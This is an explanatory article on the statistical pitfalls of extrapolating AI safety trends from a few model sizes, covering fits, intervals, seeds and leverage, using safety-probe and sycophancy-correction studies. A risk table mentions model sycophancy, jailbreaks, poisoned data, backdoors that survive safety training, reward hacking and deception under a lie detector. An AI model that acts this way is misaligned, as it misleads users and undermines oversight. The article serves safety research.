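# Statistical pitfalls in extrapolating safety trends from a few model sizes

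## How a safety trend across model sizes is drawn

Developers of large language models usually release them in several sizes. Safety researchers measure how often models of a few sizes show an unwanted behaviour, such as endorsing a user's mistaken opinion or giving instructions for a crime, and draw a line through the results. They then extend the line to predict how larger models will behave. Predicting beyond the measured range of sizes is called extrapolation, and it is riskier than it looks on a neat chart.

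Researchers outside the companies with the largest models often have to extrapolate from smaller ones. Many of those companies sell access to a model's replies but keep its inner workings private, and some alignment and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) needs those inner workings, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, fill part of the gap. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the most advanced of them trail the best proprietary models by only several months. But experiments that retrain a model many times are expensive, so they are usually run on small models. A researcher who finds a behaviour in a model with 3 billion parameters then has to estimate whether it would also appear in a model a hundred times larger.

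In *Position* (2025), Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues at the company Martian argue for a law that would make frontier laboratories release small "analog" versions of their largest models, because they believe safety methods developed on small open models reliably transfer to much larger ones. Their most direct evidence concerns steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. In the experiments they cite, vectors transferred successfully from a model of 0.5 billion parameters to models of 1.5 and 3 billion, and from 1 billion to 8 billion, an increase of at most eight times. The proposed analogs would have between 0.5% and 5% of the frontier model's parameters, so the frontier model would be 20 to 200 times larger. They cite other kinds of evidence over wider gaps, but the steering results would have to be extrapolated across most of this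 one.

### Sizes, families and seeds

"Model size" normally means the number of parameters in a model, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and 1B stands for one billion. Size is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Canale (2026) notes in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that the total and active parameter counts of these models can differ by a factor of ten or more.

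A model family is a group of models of different sizes released together under one name. Pythia has 16 models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Qwen2.5 has seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B, and Llama 3 comes in 8B, 70B and 405B. A scale point is a size at which somebody has measured a behaviour. The span of a fit is its largest size divided by its smallest, which is 144 for the whole of Qwen2.5 and about 51 for Llama 3.

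Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The number of training tokens measures how much text the model processed. The result is a base model. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Anyone comparing sizes needs to know which kind each model is, because this later training can matter more than size. *aiXamine* (2026), a broad comparison of models on safety and security tests, found that it was the main factor in how a model balances caution and usefulness.

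Finally, because training involves chance, two runs that differ only in their seed (the random starting state) produce somewhat different models with somewhat different scores. Repeating a run with new seeds shows how large this variation is. With only one run per size, researchers cannot tell it apart from an effect of size.

### From four measurements to a forecast

The Gemma-3 family is a convenient example because it has four sizes and a trend that looks worrying. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generated fresh harmful prompts from documented incidents, gave them to the models, and used another language model to judge whether each reply was safe. The share judged unsafe was 6.2% at 1B, 8.6% at 4B, 15.6% at 12B and 14.5% at 27B. On inspection, the larger model often added an ethical disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content in full.

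The trend depends heavily on the choice of test. On the older, fixed tests of *aiXamine*, the same family scores 93.3% safe at 1B and 92.2% at 27B. This is nearly flat, so a researcher with only those results would have had no trend to extrapolate.

Next come the axes. On an ordinary horizontal axis, 1B and 4B sit almost on top of each other while 27B stands far off to the right. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal multiplications, so the step from 1B to 10B is as wide as the step from 10B to 100B. Researchers often make the vertical axis logarithmic too, because they expect a power law:

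y = A × N^k

Here y is the measured quantity, N is the model size, A is a constant and k is the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log A + k × log N

which is the equation of a straight line with slope k. Suppose an unsafe rate is 2% at 1B and the exponent is 0.5. Multiplying the size by four then multiplies the rate by the square root of four, which is two, so the rate is 4% at 4B, 8% at 16B and 16% at 64B. Every step has the same width and the same height on logarithmic axes, and the points line up. The slope between any two neighbouring sizes, the local slope, is 0.5 throughout.

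In the same example, the power law gives a rate of 64% at 1,024B and 128% at 4,096B, but a rate can't exceed 100%. A power law for a percentage can therefore hold over only part of the range. Canale makes the same objection to fitting a power law to a count of successful attacks when the number of attempts is limited.

Real data points do not fall exactly on a line, so the researcher needs a rule for choosing one. The usual rule is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The fits below apply this rule to the four Gemma-3 rates and are not results from Deniz and colleagues. With both axes logarithmic, the fit gives an exponent of 0.29, so the unsafe rate is multiplied by about 1.22 with each doubling of size. For a hypothetical 270B Gemma-3 model, ten times the size of the largest real one, the forecast is an unsafe rate of 32%.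 The same data give a forecast of 22% with a logarithmic axis for size and an ordinary one for the rate, and 91% with two ordinary axes.

Goodness of fit does not settle which to believe. The common measure is R², the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for, and for the power law it is 0.90 here. The local slopes are uneven: 0.24 from 1B to 4B, 0.54 from 4B to 12B, and −0.09 from 12B to 27B. The last may well be noise, since the benchmark has roughly 1,770 prompts, which puts the sampling error on each rate at a little under one percentage point. A standard 95% interval for the exponent runs from about zero to 0.59, and the matching interval for the fitted line at 270B runs from 10% to just over 100%. So even an R² of 0.90 is compatible with hardly any growth. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) warns that R² can be high even when the data follow no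 power law, though it is discussing a different use of such fits, the frequency of events of different sizes.

A better check is to leave out the largest model, fit a line to the others, and compare its prediction with the largest model's measured result. For Gemma-3, a line fitted to the three smaller sizes predicts an unsafe rate of 19.6% at 27B, but the measured rate is 14.5%. Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, carried out this kind of check thoroughly on nine language tasks. Their models are tiny by present standards, but the procedure is still useful. They trained eight small models, fine-tuned each one five times per task with different seeds, fitted a line on logarithmic axes to all the results, and used it to predict the score of a model about ten times larger, with 85 million parameters.

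Ivgi and colleagues predicted a score of 0.893 on a reading-comprehension task, where the fit had an R² of 0.998, and the actual score was 0.880. On a test of grammatical judgement with an R² of 0.845, they predicted 0.305 and got 0.369. On a yes-or-no question task, scores did not change steadily with model size and R² was 0.749, yet they predicted 0.708 and got 0.715. A poor fit can still give an accurate prediction, perhaps because the scores were changing little anyway. They also found that the slope depended on how carefully they had tuned the training settings at each size. On the reading task, error fell with an exponent of −0.22 with tuning and −0.30 without, because the untuned small models performed worse than they could have, which made increasing model size look more helpful than it was.

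Recording the forecast before measuring the larger model, as *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) does, is stricter still because it removes the temptation to pick the axes afterwards. Researchers still rarely know in advance how far they can extrapolate a fitted line. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, mostly about general performance rather than safety. Many did not report how many data points they had fitted, and those that did used anywhere from four to several hundred. The survey found no consensus on how far beyond the data a fit stays accurate.

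### How much evidence the published trends rest on

Safety trends usually fall at the bottom of that range or below it. In an unreviewed, single-author preprint from October 2026, Canale collected reported trends by type of risk and noted the direction of each. Canale also ran correction experiments on two families. Most of the collected comparisons cover two to five sizes within one family. The table below lists some of them.

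| Risk | Worse in larger models | Better in larger models | Flat or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) | Attacks that pack many examples into one prompt need fewer of them | Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack, 2.7B to 52B | No correlation with size within families, 7B to 70B |
| Poisoned training data | More susceptible, 1.5B to 72B | No entry | Fragile, with no reported size trend |
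| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | More sycophantic, in one family up to 540B | A related fault, reliance on language shortcuts in image questions, fell from 7B to 72B | Common across assistants |
| Truthfulness and calibration (confidence that matches accuracy) | Largest pretrained models least truthful | Calibration improves | Accuracy rises, honesty does not |
| Deception and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) | Backdoors survive safety training best in the largest models | Less undetected deception under a lie detector, 1B to 405B | No entry |
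| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) | More capable agents often exploit badly specified goals | A 6.9B model over-optimised less than a 1B model | Weak dependence on size, two sizes tested |

The rows in the table show no single trend, which is unsurprising because they measure different things. Even the same pair of models can show opposite trends. One preprint in the table compares the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model family that takes images as well as text. Visual sycophancy rises from 72.4% to 95.3% with size, while reliance on language shortcuts falls from 27.5% to 4.7%. A reader could therefore conclude from these two models that "safety" improves or worsens with size, depending on the measure.

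The deception entry depends on conditions that its table cell leaves out. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a lie detector to pick out replies for expensive human review during training. When the detector caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% at 1B to 14% at 405B. According to Canale, the trend is robust only for detectors that catch at least 80%, and Hollinsworth and colleagues report that the method is sensitive to differences between the data used to train the detector and the data it later judges. A researcher who extends the trend to a larger model also assumes that the detector will work as well on that model.

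A formula in Canale shows how uncertain a trend drawn from two to five sizes can be. Let σ be the typical scatter of the points around the fitted line, in natural logarithms, so that 0.2 means roughly 20%. For five sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis over a hundredfold span, the 95% margin on the exponent is ±0.87σ. For three sizes over the same span, it is ±3.9σ. With a scatter of 20%, the margins are about ±0.17 for five sizes and ±0.78 for three, and a margin of 0.78 is usually too wide to distinguish a risk that grows quickly from one that shrinks. With two sizes, the line passes through both points exactly, so the chart looks perfect even though the scatter can't be estimated.

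A trend can also be drawn through more models. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), which tests models that write action plans for robots, draws its trends through 18 open models. As size increased, the rate of safe plans rose 0.45 times as fast as the rate of workable plans, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.55, which rules out equal pace. But 18 open models are unlikely to share one training recipe, so adding models probably also adds differences other than size.

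Such a line can mislead for four reasons. When the points are few and noisy, chance alone can change its slope. A scoring rule that gives credit only for entirely correct answers can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump at some size (apparent emergence). The curve may bend or reverse beyond the largest measured size, as in U-shaped scaling, where performance falls as models grow and then recovers. The models may also differ in training data, training length or tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), and any of these differences could be the real cause of the trend.

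## Three sizes against seven: the error of safety probes

A trend through three points can look convincing. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested a new way of training models to refuse harmful requests. The standard method, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, to make the safe reply more likely relative to the unsafe one. The pairs normally come in random order, but Kumar and colleagues presented them in three stages, from easy to hard. A pair counted as easy if the model's reply before this training resembled the safe one.

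Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods on three sets of harmful prompts, using another language model to judge the replies. In the Qwen3 family, the curriculum produced a lower rate of harmful replies than the standard method, by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7B, 13 at 4B and 29 at 8B. All three figures come from a single seed. They conclude that the value of the curriculum grows with scale, and the gains do increase across the three sizes.

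A reader can fit the line to the three published gains by hand. (The calculations here are not results from Kumar and colleagues.) Measuring size in doublings puts the models at 0.77, 2 and 3 on the horizontal axis, the base-2 logarithms of 1.7, 4 and 8. The average position is 1.92 and the average gain is 14.5 points. Multiplying each model's distance from the average position by its distance from the average gain gives three products that add up to 30.4. The squares of the horizontal distances add up to 2.51. Dividing 30.4 by 2.51 gives the least-squares slope, 12.1 points per doubling. R² is 0.976, and every gain is within 2.5 points of the line.

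But the 95% interval for that slope runs from −12 to 37 points per doubling, so the data are also consistent with the curriculum becoming less effective as models grow.

This is because any two points fix a straight line, so only the remaining points can show how far results scatter around it. Statisticians call the number of remaining points the degrees of freedom, and with three sizes it is one. Here the misses of 1.1, 2.5 and 1.4 points give an estimated scatter of 3.0 points. Dividing that by the square root of 2.51 gives a standard error of 1.9 for the slope.

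With hundreds of points, the 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 8 to 16. But an estimate of scatter with only one degree of freedom is unreliable. If the noise is normally distributed, the estimate is less than half the true scatter 38% of the time, and less than a tenth of it 8% of the time. The t value replaces 1.96 to allow for such underestimates. With one degree of freedom it is 12.7, which turns a standard error of 1.9 into a margin of 24.

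Kumar and colleagues also trained the 8B model with three seeds on a slightly different split of the data, and the average gain was 24.8 points. Replacing 29 with 24.8 lowers the slope only to 10.3, but the interval shrinks to between 1 and 20 and no longer contains zero. It shrinks because the 4B gain happens to lie closer to the new line, not because the smaller models' results are any better known. The repeated runs are a better guide to noise. At 8B, the standard deviation of the harmful reply rate across seeds was 5 to 10 points for the standard method, depending on the set of prompts, and 3 to 4 points for the curriculum. If the smaller models vary as much, the gain probably still increases from 1.7B to 8B, but the rate of increase is very uncertain.

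This line is doubtful for other reasons too. Success rates for jailbreak attacks fell by 5 points at 1.7B and by 26 to 27 points at both 4B and 8B, so on that measure the benefit seems to level off. On harmful prompts, models from other families that are close in size to the 8B model had average gains of only 8.2 points (Llama-3-8B) and 7.7 points (Yi-1.5-9B). Kumar and colleagues also started from versions of the Qwen3 models whose refusals had already been removed. One developer made the 1.7B and 4B versions and another made the 8B version, which could explain part of the jump at 8B.

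### How precision grows with the number of sizes

The margins that Canale gives for an exponent come from a formula for m sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis:

margin = t × σ / √S, where S = (R × ln 10)² × m(m + 1) / [12(m − 1)]

Here σ is again the scatter in natural logarithms, t is the t value for m − 2 degrees of freedom, and R is the span in factors of ten. The table applies the formula to a hundredfold span (R = 2). Its last two columns show what happens when results are pure noise, unrelated to size.

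| Sizes | t value | 95% margin on the exponent | Noise alone rises or falls steadily | Noise alone gives R² above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 3.9σ | 1 in 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 4.3 | 1.25σ | 1 in 12 | 5% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.87σ | 1 in 60 | 1.4% |
| 6 | 2.8 | 0.72σ | 1 in 360 | 0.4% |

Adding a fourth size reduces the margin by far the most, to about a third. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the fall in t, because S rises by only 11%. Each further size reduces the margin by less. A wider span also helps, since the margin is inversely proportional to R. With three sizes over a tenfold span, the margin is 7.8σ. To estimate an exponent to within 0.1 over a hundredfold span, a researcher needs scatter below 2.6% with three sizes, or below 14% with six.

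The noise columns come from counting and probability. Three unrelated results can come in six orders, and two of those orders, steadily up and steadily down, look like a trend. If a researcher tracks ten unrelated behaviours at three sizes, and none of the behaviours depends on size, the researcher should still expect about three to rise or fall steadily. A paper that reported only those three would look like strong evidence of scaling. An R² at least as high as the curriculum's 0.976 occurs in about one in ten sets of three noise results.

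Fitting a curve instead of a straight line doesn't help. A curve with three adjustable numbers, such as a parabola, passes exactly through the results for three sizes, so its R² is 1 and no degrees of freedom remain to test the fit. Extending a parabola through the three curriculum gains to 32B gives a gain of 79 points, compared with 52 for the straight line. A gain of 79 points would require the standard method to leave at least 79% of replies harmful, which is not much better than the 8B model's 89% before any of this training.

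### Probes on twenty models

Seven sizes of one family allow a much better test of how many sizes are enough. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Yuchen Wu and Jerry Wei studied safety probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and estimate whether the text is harmful, false or otherwise unwanted. Probes add very little to the computation needed to run a model, so they are suitable for monitoring every conversation. Each new model needs its own probe, and Wu and Wei wanted to predict how good that probe would be before anyone trained it.

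Wu and Wei used 20 base models from five families: all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, four sizes each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, three of Ministral-3 and two of OLMo-3. They trained two probe designs. One reads a single layer of the model at the last token, and the other, called CC++, reads every layer at every token. They trained each probe on between 32 and a million labelled examples and repeated every combination with three seeds, which changed the examples drawn.

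The examples came from six new datasets on truth, sycophancy, policy violations, general harm, jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in data that an AI agent reads). Each consists of pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, the truth dataset pairs the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army with the false statement that he served in the Marine Corps. Existing public datasets were too easy to leave much room for a trend. A classifier that looks only at which words occur could separate the labels at least moderately well on the 14 that Wu and Wei could check this way, and a CC++ probe scored 0.90 or more out of 1 on half of them after only 32 examples.

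The probes are scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen unwanted example above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Wu and Wei analysed the probe error, 1 minus the AUROC. On the truth dataset, with a million labels, the error of the CC++ probe fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. They fitted a power law, E = A × N^(−α), where a positive α means the error falls as model size N grows. For the seven Qwen2.5 models, α is 0.216, so each doubling of model size removes about 14% of the error. Although R² is 0.94, lower than for the three curriculum gains, the slope is estimated much more precisely. A conventional 95% interval for α, calculated from the R² and the number of points, runs from about 0.15 to 0.28.

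The same results look different with AUROC on the vertical axis. Removing 14% of the error raises the score by 0.025 at the small end of the family but by only 0.008 at the large end. The trend flattens as it approaches 1, so a reader might conclude that larger models had almost stopped producing better probes. Wu and Wei warn that any bounded score can make a smooth trend look like saturation. They also checked for real saturation by fitting formulas that allow the error to level off at a floor. Across the six datasets, no estimated floor was higher than 0.002.

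The amount of training data for the probe affects the slope as well. With very few labels, every probe is close to guessing and size makes little difference. Wu and Wei describe the improvement with D labels as

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

where E(N) is the lowest error that a model of that size allows and B is a constant for the family. The smallest Qwen2.5 model needs about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, and the largest needs about 240. According to this formula, the average slope across the family would be about 0.18 with 1,000 labels, 0.26 with 10,000 and 0.22 with a million. A team that had only a modest number of labels would therefore measure a different exponent, even with no noise at all.

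### Refitting the law on fewer sizes

To find out how much the exponent depends on the number of sizes, Wu and Wei refitted the law separately to each of the 21 possible runs of two to seven Qwen2.5 models adjacent in size. The last column below is an added calculation. It starts from a model with a probe error of 0.10 and uses the lowest and highest exponents to forecast the error at ten times the size.

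| Sizes in the run | Number of runs | Span | Range of α | Forecast error at ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.9 to 3.1 | −0.08 to 0.57 | 0.121 to 0.027 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.3 to 6.2 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.079 to 0.052 |
| 4 | 4 | 9.5 to 15.4 | 0.17 to 0.25 | 0.068 to 0.057 |
| 5 | 3 | 21 to 30 | 0.17 to 0.24 | 0.067 to 0.058 |
| 6 | 2 | 47 to 66 | 0.20 to 0.21 | 0.063 to 0.062 |
| 7 | 1 | 147 | 0.216 | 0.061 |

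With two sizes, even the direction of the trend depends on which pair a researcher has. With three or more, the error falls in every run, and Wu and Wei conclude that in Qwen2.5 about four sizes over a tenfold span are enough to estimate the exponent closely. The single-layer probe gives similar results, with exponents between 0.19 and 0.34 on three sizes and between 0.22 and 0.33 on four.

The table makes the improvement look somewhat neater than it is. Longer runs share most of their models (the two runs of six have five sizes in common), so their results are bound to be similar, and there are fewer runs to compare. Longer runs also cover a wider span, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the span and how much from the number of sizes.

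Still, the refitted exponents vary about as much as the precision formula predicts. The seven Qwen2.5 errors scatter around their line by about 10%, which at the spans in the table implies a standard error of about 0.17 for two sizes, 0.09 for three and 0.05 for four. So three sizes gave a usable slope here, but a researcher who had only three would not have known that the scatter was 10%. Estimating the scatter from those same three points requires the t value of 12.7, which typically widens the margin of error to about 1, five times the exponent.

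### Forecasts of larger models

Wu and Wei also tested whether the fitted law predicts the error for a model outside the fit. For Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, they fitted the law to the smallest sizes, always at least three, and forecast the error at the next size up. With six datasets and two kinds of probe, this gave 72 forecasts. The law came within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of them and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest fitted models, which a practitioner might draw by eye, came within 0.02 in 54%.

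In that comparison, the straight line uses fewer points than the law and also fits the raw error instead of its logarithm, so either difference could explain the law's advantage. Wu and Wei also fitted a line to the raw error at all the fitted sizes. It did worse than the two-point line, coming within 0.02 in 46% of cases, so most of the law's advantage seems to come from using the logarithm.

A longer extrapolation supports the same conclusion. Using only the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, Wu and Wei forecast probe error for the two largest, which are roughly 11 and 24 times the size of the largest model used in the fit. The law came within 0.02 of the measured error in 68% of 22 forecasts. A line through two of the small models on logarithmic axes was that close in 59%, and a line fitted to the raw error of all three was that close in 14%.

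The benefit of extra sizes is less clear from the forecasts than from the refits. On Qwen2.5, accurate forecasts rose from 7 of 12 with three sizes in the fit to 10 of 12 with six. A difference of three forecasts could easily be chance. The forecasts from three sizes are also all for the 7B model, while those from six are all for the 72B model. The 7B model lies above the family's line on the truth dataset and is one of the worst fits on jailbreaks, so it may be harder to predict. When Wu and Wei forecast the 72B model from only the three smallest sizes, 8 of 11 forecasts were within 0.02.

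A tolerance of 0.02 is also generous when the error is only about 0.06. Adjacent model sizes often have similar errors, so a forecaster could do fairly well by assuming that the next model will match the last one. Wu and Wei tested this no-change rule, the simplest alternative to the law, and counted a forecast as correct if it was within 25% of the measured error. The law was correct in 72% of cases (the same share as before, by coincidence) and the no-change rule in 49%. The law therefore does better, but by an uncertain amount. The 95% interval for the difference, which allows for dependence between forecasts made with the same probe, dataset and family, runs from 8 to 39 percentage points.

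### Intervals that count only the seeds

For Ministral-3, which has just three sizes, Wu and Wei report an exponent of 0.104 on the truth dataset, with a 90% interval from 0.066 to 0.140. An estimate from three points should not be nearly that precise.

The explanation lies in how they calculated it. For each model, they drew three results at random from its three seeds, allowing repeats, then averaged them and refitted the line. They did this 200 times and reported the range that held the middle 90% of the exponents. The interval shows how far the exponent would move if somebody retrained the probes on the same three language models. It cannot show how far the exponent would move if Mistral, the company behind the family, had released three other sizes, because the same three models appear in every refit. (With only three seeds to draw from, the method also understates the seed noise itself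 by nearly a fifth.)

A conventional interval is based on how far the models lie from the line. For Ministral-3 the largest miss is 0.006, on an error of about 0.085, which suggests a 90% margin of roughly ±0.6 and a 95% margin of at least ±1. These margins are probably too wide, since they don't use any information from other families. If Ministral-3 scatters around its line by 10%, as Qwen2.5 does, the 90% margin is a little over ±0.2. Even that is too wide to establish from these three sizes that the error falls at all. The way Mistral made the three models is a further complication.

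Wu and Wei acknowledge that the intervals reflect only the variation between seeds. Based on a comparison with Qwen2.5 runs of a similar span, they leave open whether Ministral-3's exponent really differs. Even with all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the seed-only 90% interval is narrower than a conventional one, at 0.205 to 0.225 compared with about 0.17 to 0.27. Canale therefore recommends resampling the sizes as well as the seeds and prompts. Seeds still matter, because two extra runs at 72B in Canale's experiments moved the exponent for correcting sycophancy from 0.89 to 0.83.

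An interval can also be far too narrow when there are plenty of data points. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a well-known 2022 study of how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text. One of the 2022 study's methods gave an exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points and found an interval about 50 times wider. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of experiments, the published precision would have required around 600,000 training runs, but the original team probably did fewer than 500.

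The cause in that case was a fitting program that stopped too early, including on the resampled data, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values and the interval came out tiny. The mistake also affected the forecast. The faulty fit implied that a large model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected one gave about 20, in line with the study's other two methods. A quick check of the reported margin against the number of points would have exposed the problem.

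### Why the probe errors were so regular

Some of the regularity comes from careful measurement. Wu and Wei tested every probe on the same 36,000 examples, so sampling error was small, and averaging over three seeds reduced the noise further. They also tuned each probe separately for each run, which avoids the poor tuning that handicapped small models in Ivgi and colleagues' experiments. The AUROC uses the full ranking of the examples, so a slightly better probe gets a slightly better score. By contrast, the curriculum gains depend on a judge that labels each reply safe or unsafe.

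The quantity being measured probably matters at least as much. A probe measures how clearly a model represents a distinction such as true against false, and larger models trained on more text may well represent most things more clearly. Probe error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of dataset and model family, for both kinds of probe. In OLMo-3 it also fell during pretraining, from 0.286 after 10,000 steps of the 7B model to 0.111 in the released version. Sycophancy and refusal depend heavily on what developers do after pretraining, so expecting the same of them would be a mistake.

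Even here, the exponent differs between model families. On the truth dataset, doubling model size removes 24% of the CC++ probe's error in Qwen3.5 but only 7% in Ministral-3. On policy violations in Gemma-4, α is 0.04, so doubling removes less than 3%. A researcher who had studied only Qwen2.5 could have correctly predicted that error falls with size in these families but badly misjudged how fast.

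A law fitted to base models can give poor forecasts for instruction-tuned models, even when the exponents are similar. Wu and Wei tested the instruction-tuned versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models with the single-layer probe and up to 100,000 labels. The exponent was 0.30, close to the base models' 0.27, but the errors were lower. The laws fitted to base models overestimated them in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average. When Wu and Wei instead fitted the size law to the instruction-tuned models, with 100,000 labels, all four forecasts of the next size were within 0.02 of the measured error.

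## One training run at the largest size: the cost of correcting sycophancy

Probe error is unusually easy to measure precisely. The cost of removing an unwanted behaviour is harder to measure because every measurement takes a training run, and runs on the largest model are expensive. Canale measured such costs on the seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5B to 72B, in the same unreviewed, single-author preprint as the precision formula above. Each correction had three runs with different seeds at the six smaller sizes but only one at 72B, and for sycophancy that one run was badly misleading.

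The sycophancy test uses questions with two possible answers, and a fictional user reveals an opinion before asking each one. In one training item, a journalist called Julia doubts the benefits of research on language technology, then asks whether the model agrees that such research will do good. An answer counts as sycophantic if it matches the user's view. The correction trains the model to give the same answer with Julia's introduction as it gave without it. The target is for answers to match the user's view in at most 55% of items, with 50% as the reference level. A model could also reach this target by siding with users on some questions and against them on others, and Canale did not run the check that would rule this out.

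The cost of a correction is the number of training examples a model needs before it meets the target at two checkpoints in a row. Checkpoints come after 32 examples, 64, 128 and so on, doubling each time, so each cost is known only as a range, such as 128 to 256. Two further conditions rule out runs that meet the target by damaging the model. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, must not fall by more than two points, and the model must not simply favour one answer letter.

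Canale then converts examples into computation, which is roughly proportional to the number of examples times the number of parameters. If every size needs the same number of examples, computation grows in proportion to model size and the exponent is 1. An exponent below 1 means that computation grows more slowly than the model. Under the pilot's rule, "scaling helps" if the whole confidence interval for the exponent lies below 0.9, and computation outgrows the model if the whole interval lies above 1.1. If the interval lies entirely between those limits, computation keeps pace with the model. Any other result is undetermined. The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because the 95% applies to all five of the pilot's analyses together.

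### The rise at 72B

The models from 0.5B to 7B needed roughly the same number of examples to reduce sycophancy to the target, and the 14B and 32B models needed fewer. In the 72B run, sycophancy hovered around the target and met it only at the end of training, after 2,048 to 4,096 examples. The local slope from 32B to 72B was 4.1, which means the 72B model took about 27 times as much computation as the 32B model, though it is little more than twice the size.

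A researcher could easily have taken the exponents as a warning. The exponent was 0.89 over all seven sizes but 1.22 over the four from 7B up, so the cost of correction seemed to grow faster than model size among the most capable models. Predicting the largest model's cost from the smaller ones, as Ivgi and colleagues did, seemed to confirm that the trend changed, because the 72B cost was higher than predicted.

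Canale then trained the 72B model twice more with new seeds. Both runs met the target after 128 to 256 examples, much like the 14B and 32B runs, and fell inside the range predicted from the smaller sizes. The exponent for models of 7B and larger fell from 1.22 to 0.93, and the overall exponent from 0.89 to 0.83. The result for sycophancy is still undetermined, with an interval for the exponent of 0.52 to 1.15.

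The local slope of 4.1 was misleading, but the formal statistics had never supported the warning. With only one 72B run, the 95% interval for the exponent for models of 7B and larger was 0.17 to 2.27. A test for curvature gave a p-value of 0.33, so if the true trend were straight, chance would produce a bend at least this strong about a third of the time.

The first 72B run needed about 16 times as many examples as the other two, probably in part because of how the pilot defines cost. When the rate of sycophantic answers is near 55%, a difference of a point or two can decide whether a run succeeds now or only after the number of examples has doubled several more times. The scores themselves usually vary less. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most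 extreme case, a 1B Llama model.

Three runs are too few to tell whether the slow one was a rare accident or 72B runs fall into a fast group and a slow group. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes such a split on tasks that test models on longer inputs than they were trained on. The same model sizes gave a smooth curve with one seed and a sudden jump with another.

### Why the largest size pulls so hard

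The 72B run had so much influence because it sat at the end of the line. A point near the middle hardly tilts a fitted line, while a point at either end tilts it a lot, and statisticians call this pull leverage. If one measured value moves by δ, the least-squares slope changes by

δ × (x − x̄) / S

where x is the logarithm of that run's model size, x̄ is the average over all runs, and S is the sum of the squared distances from that average. In a fit to the 19 original sycophancy runs, doubling the cost of one 7B run raises the exponent by only 0.005. Doubling the cost of the 72B run raises it by 0.04, or by 0.17 if the fit starts at 7B.

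The table uses the same formula to estimate how much the slow run added to each exponent. These estimates are approximate and do not come from Canale, whose fit also accounts for each cost being a range.

| Sizes in the fit | Runs at 72B | Reported exponent | Part due to the slow run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B to 72B | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.5B to 72B | 3 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 7B to 72B | 1 | 1.22 | 0.69 |
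| 7B to 72B | 3 | 0.93 | 0.36 |

If the first 72B run had behaved like the other two, the exponent would have been about 0.7 over all sizes and about 0.55 from 7B up. The exponent from 7B up could therefore have come out anywhere from about 0.55 to 1.22, depending on which seed was run first. The slow first run still belongs in the data because it is evidence that correcting the 72B model sometimes takes much longer.

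Leverage also hides noise, because a point with high leverage pulls the fitted line towards itself. With one run at each of three evenly spaced sizes, an error in the result at the largest size shifts the line at that size by five sixths of the error. The point can therefore look close to the line even when it is badly wrong, so a small residual at the end of a three-point fit is weak evidence that the result is accurate.

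Extra runs therefore improve a slope estimate most at the two ends of the size range, although a researcher still needs the middle sizes to detect a bend. Runs at the top end also take the most GPU time. The two added 72B runs took 13.9 hours, compared with 68 hours for all 67 runs in the registered study.

### Noise that new seeds leave untouched

All the sycophancy runs share the same test items, so more seeds cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of questions. The 2,000 items come from only 55 questions, each asked by many different personas. The usual standard error formula assumes that items are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends treating related items as a cluster, because a cluster whose answers always agree carries no more information than a single item.

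A formula from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) credits to Kish, shows how much this can matter:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

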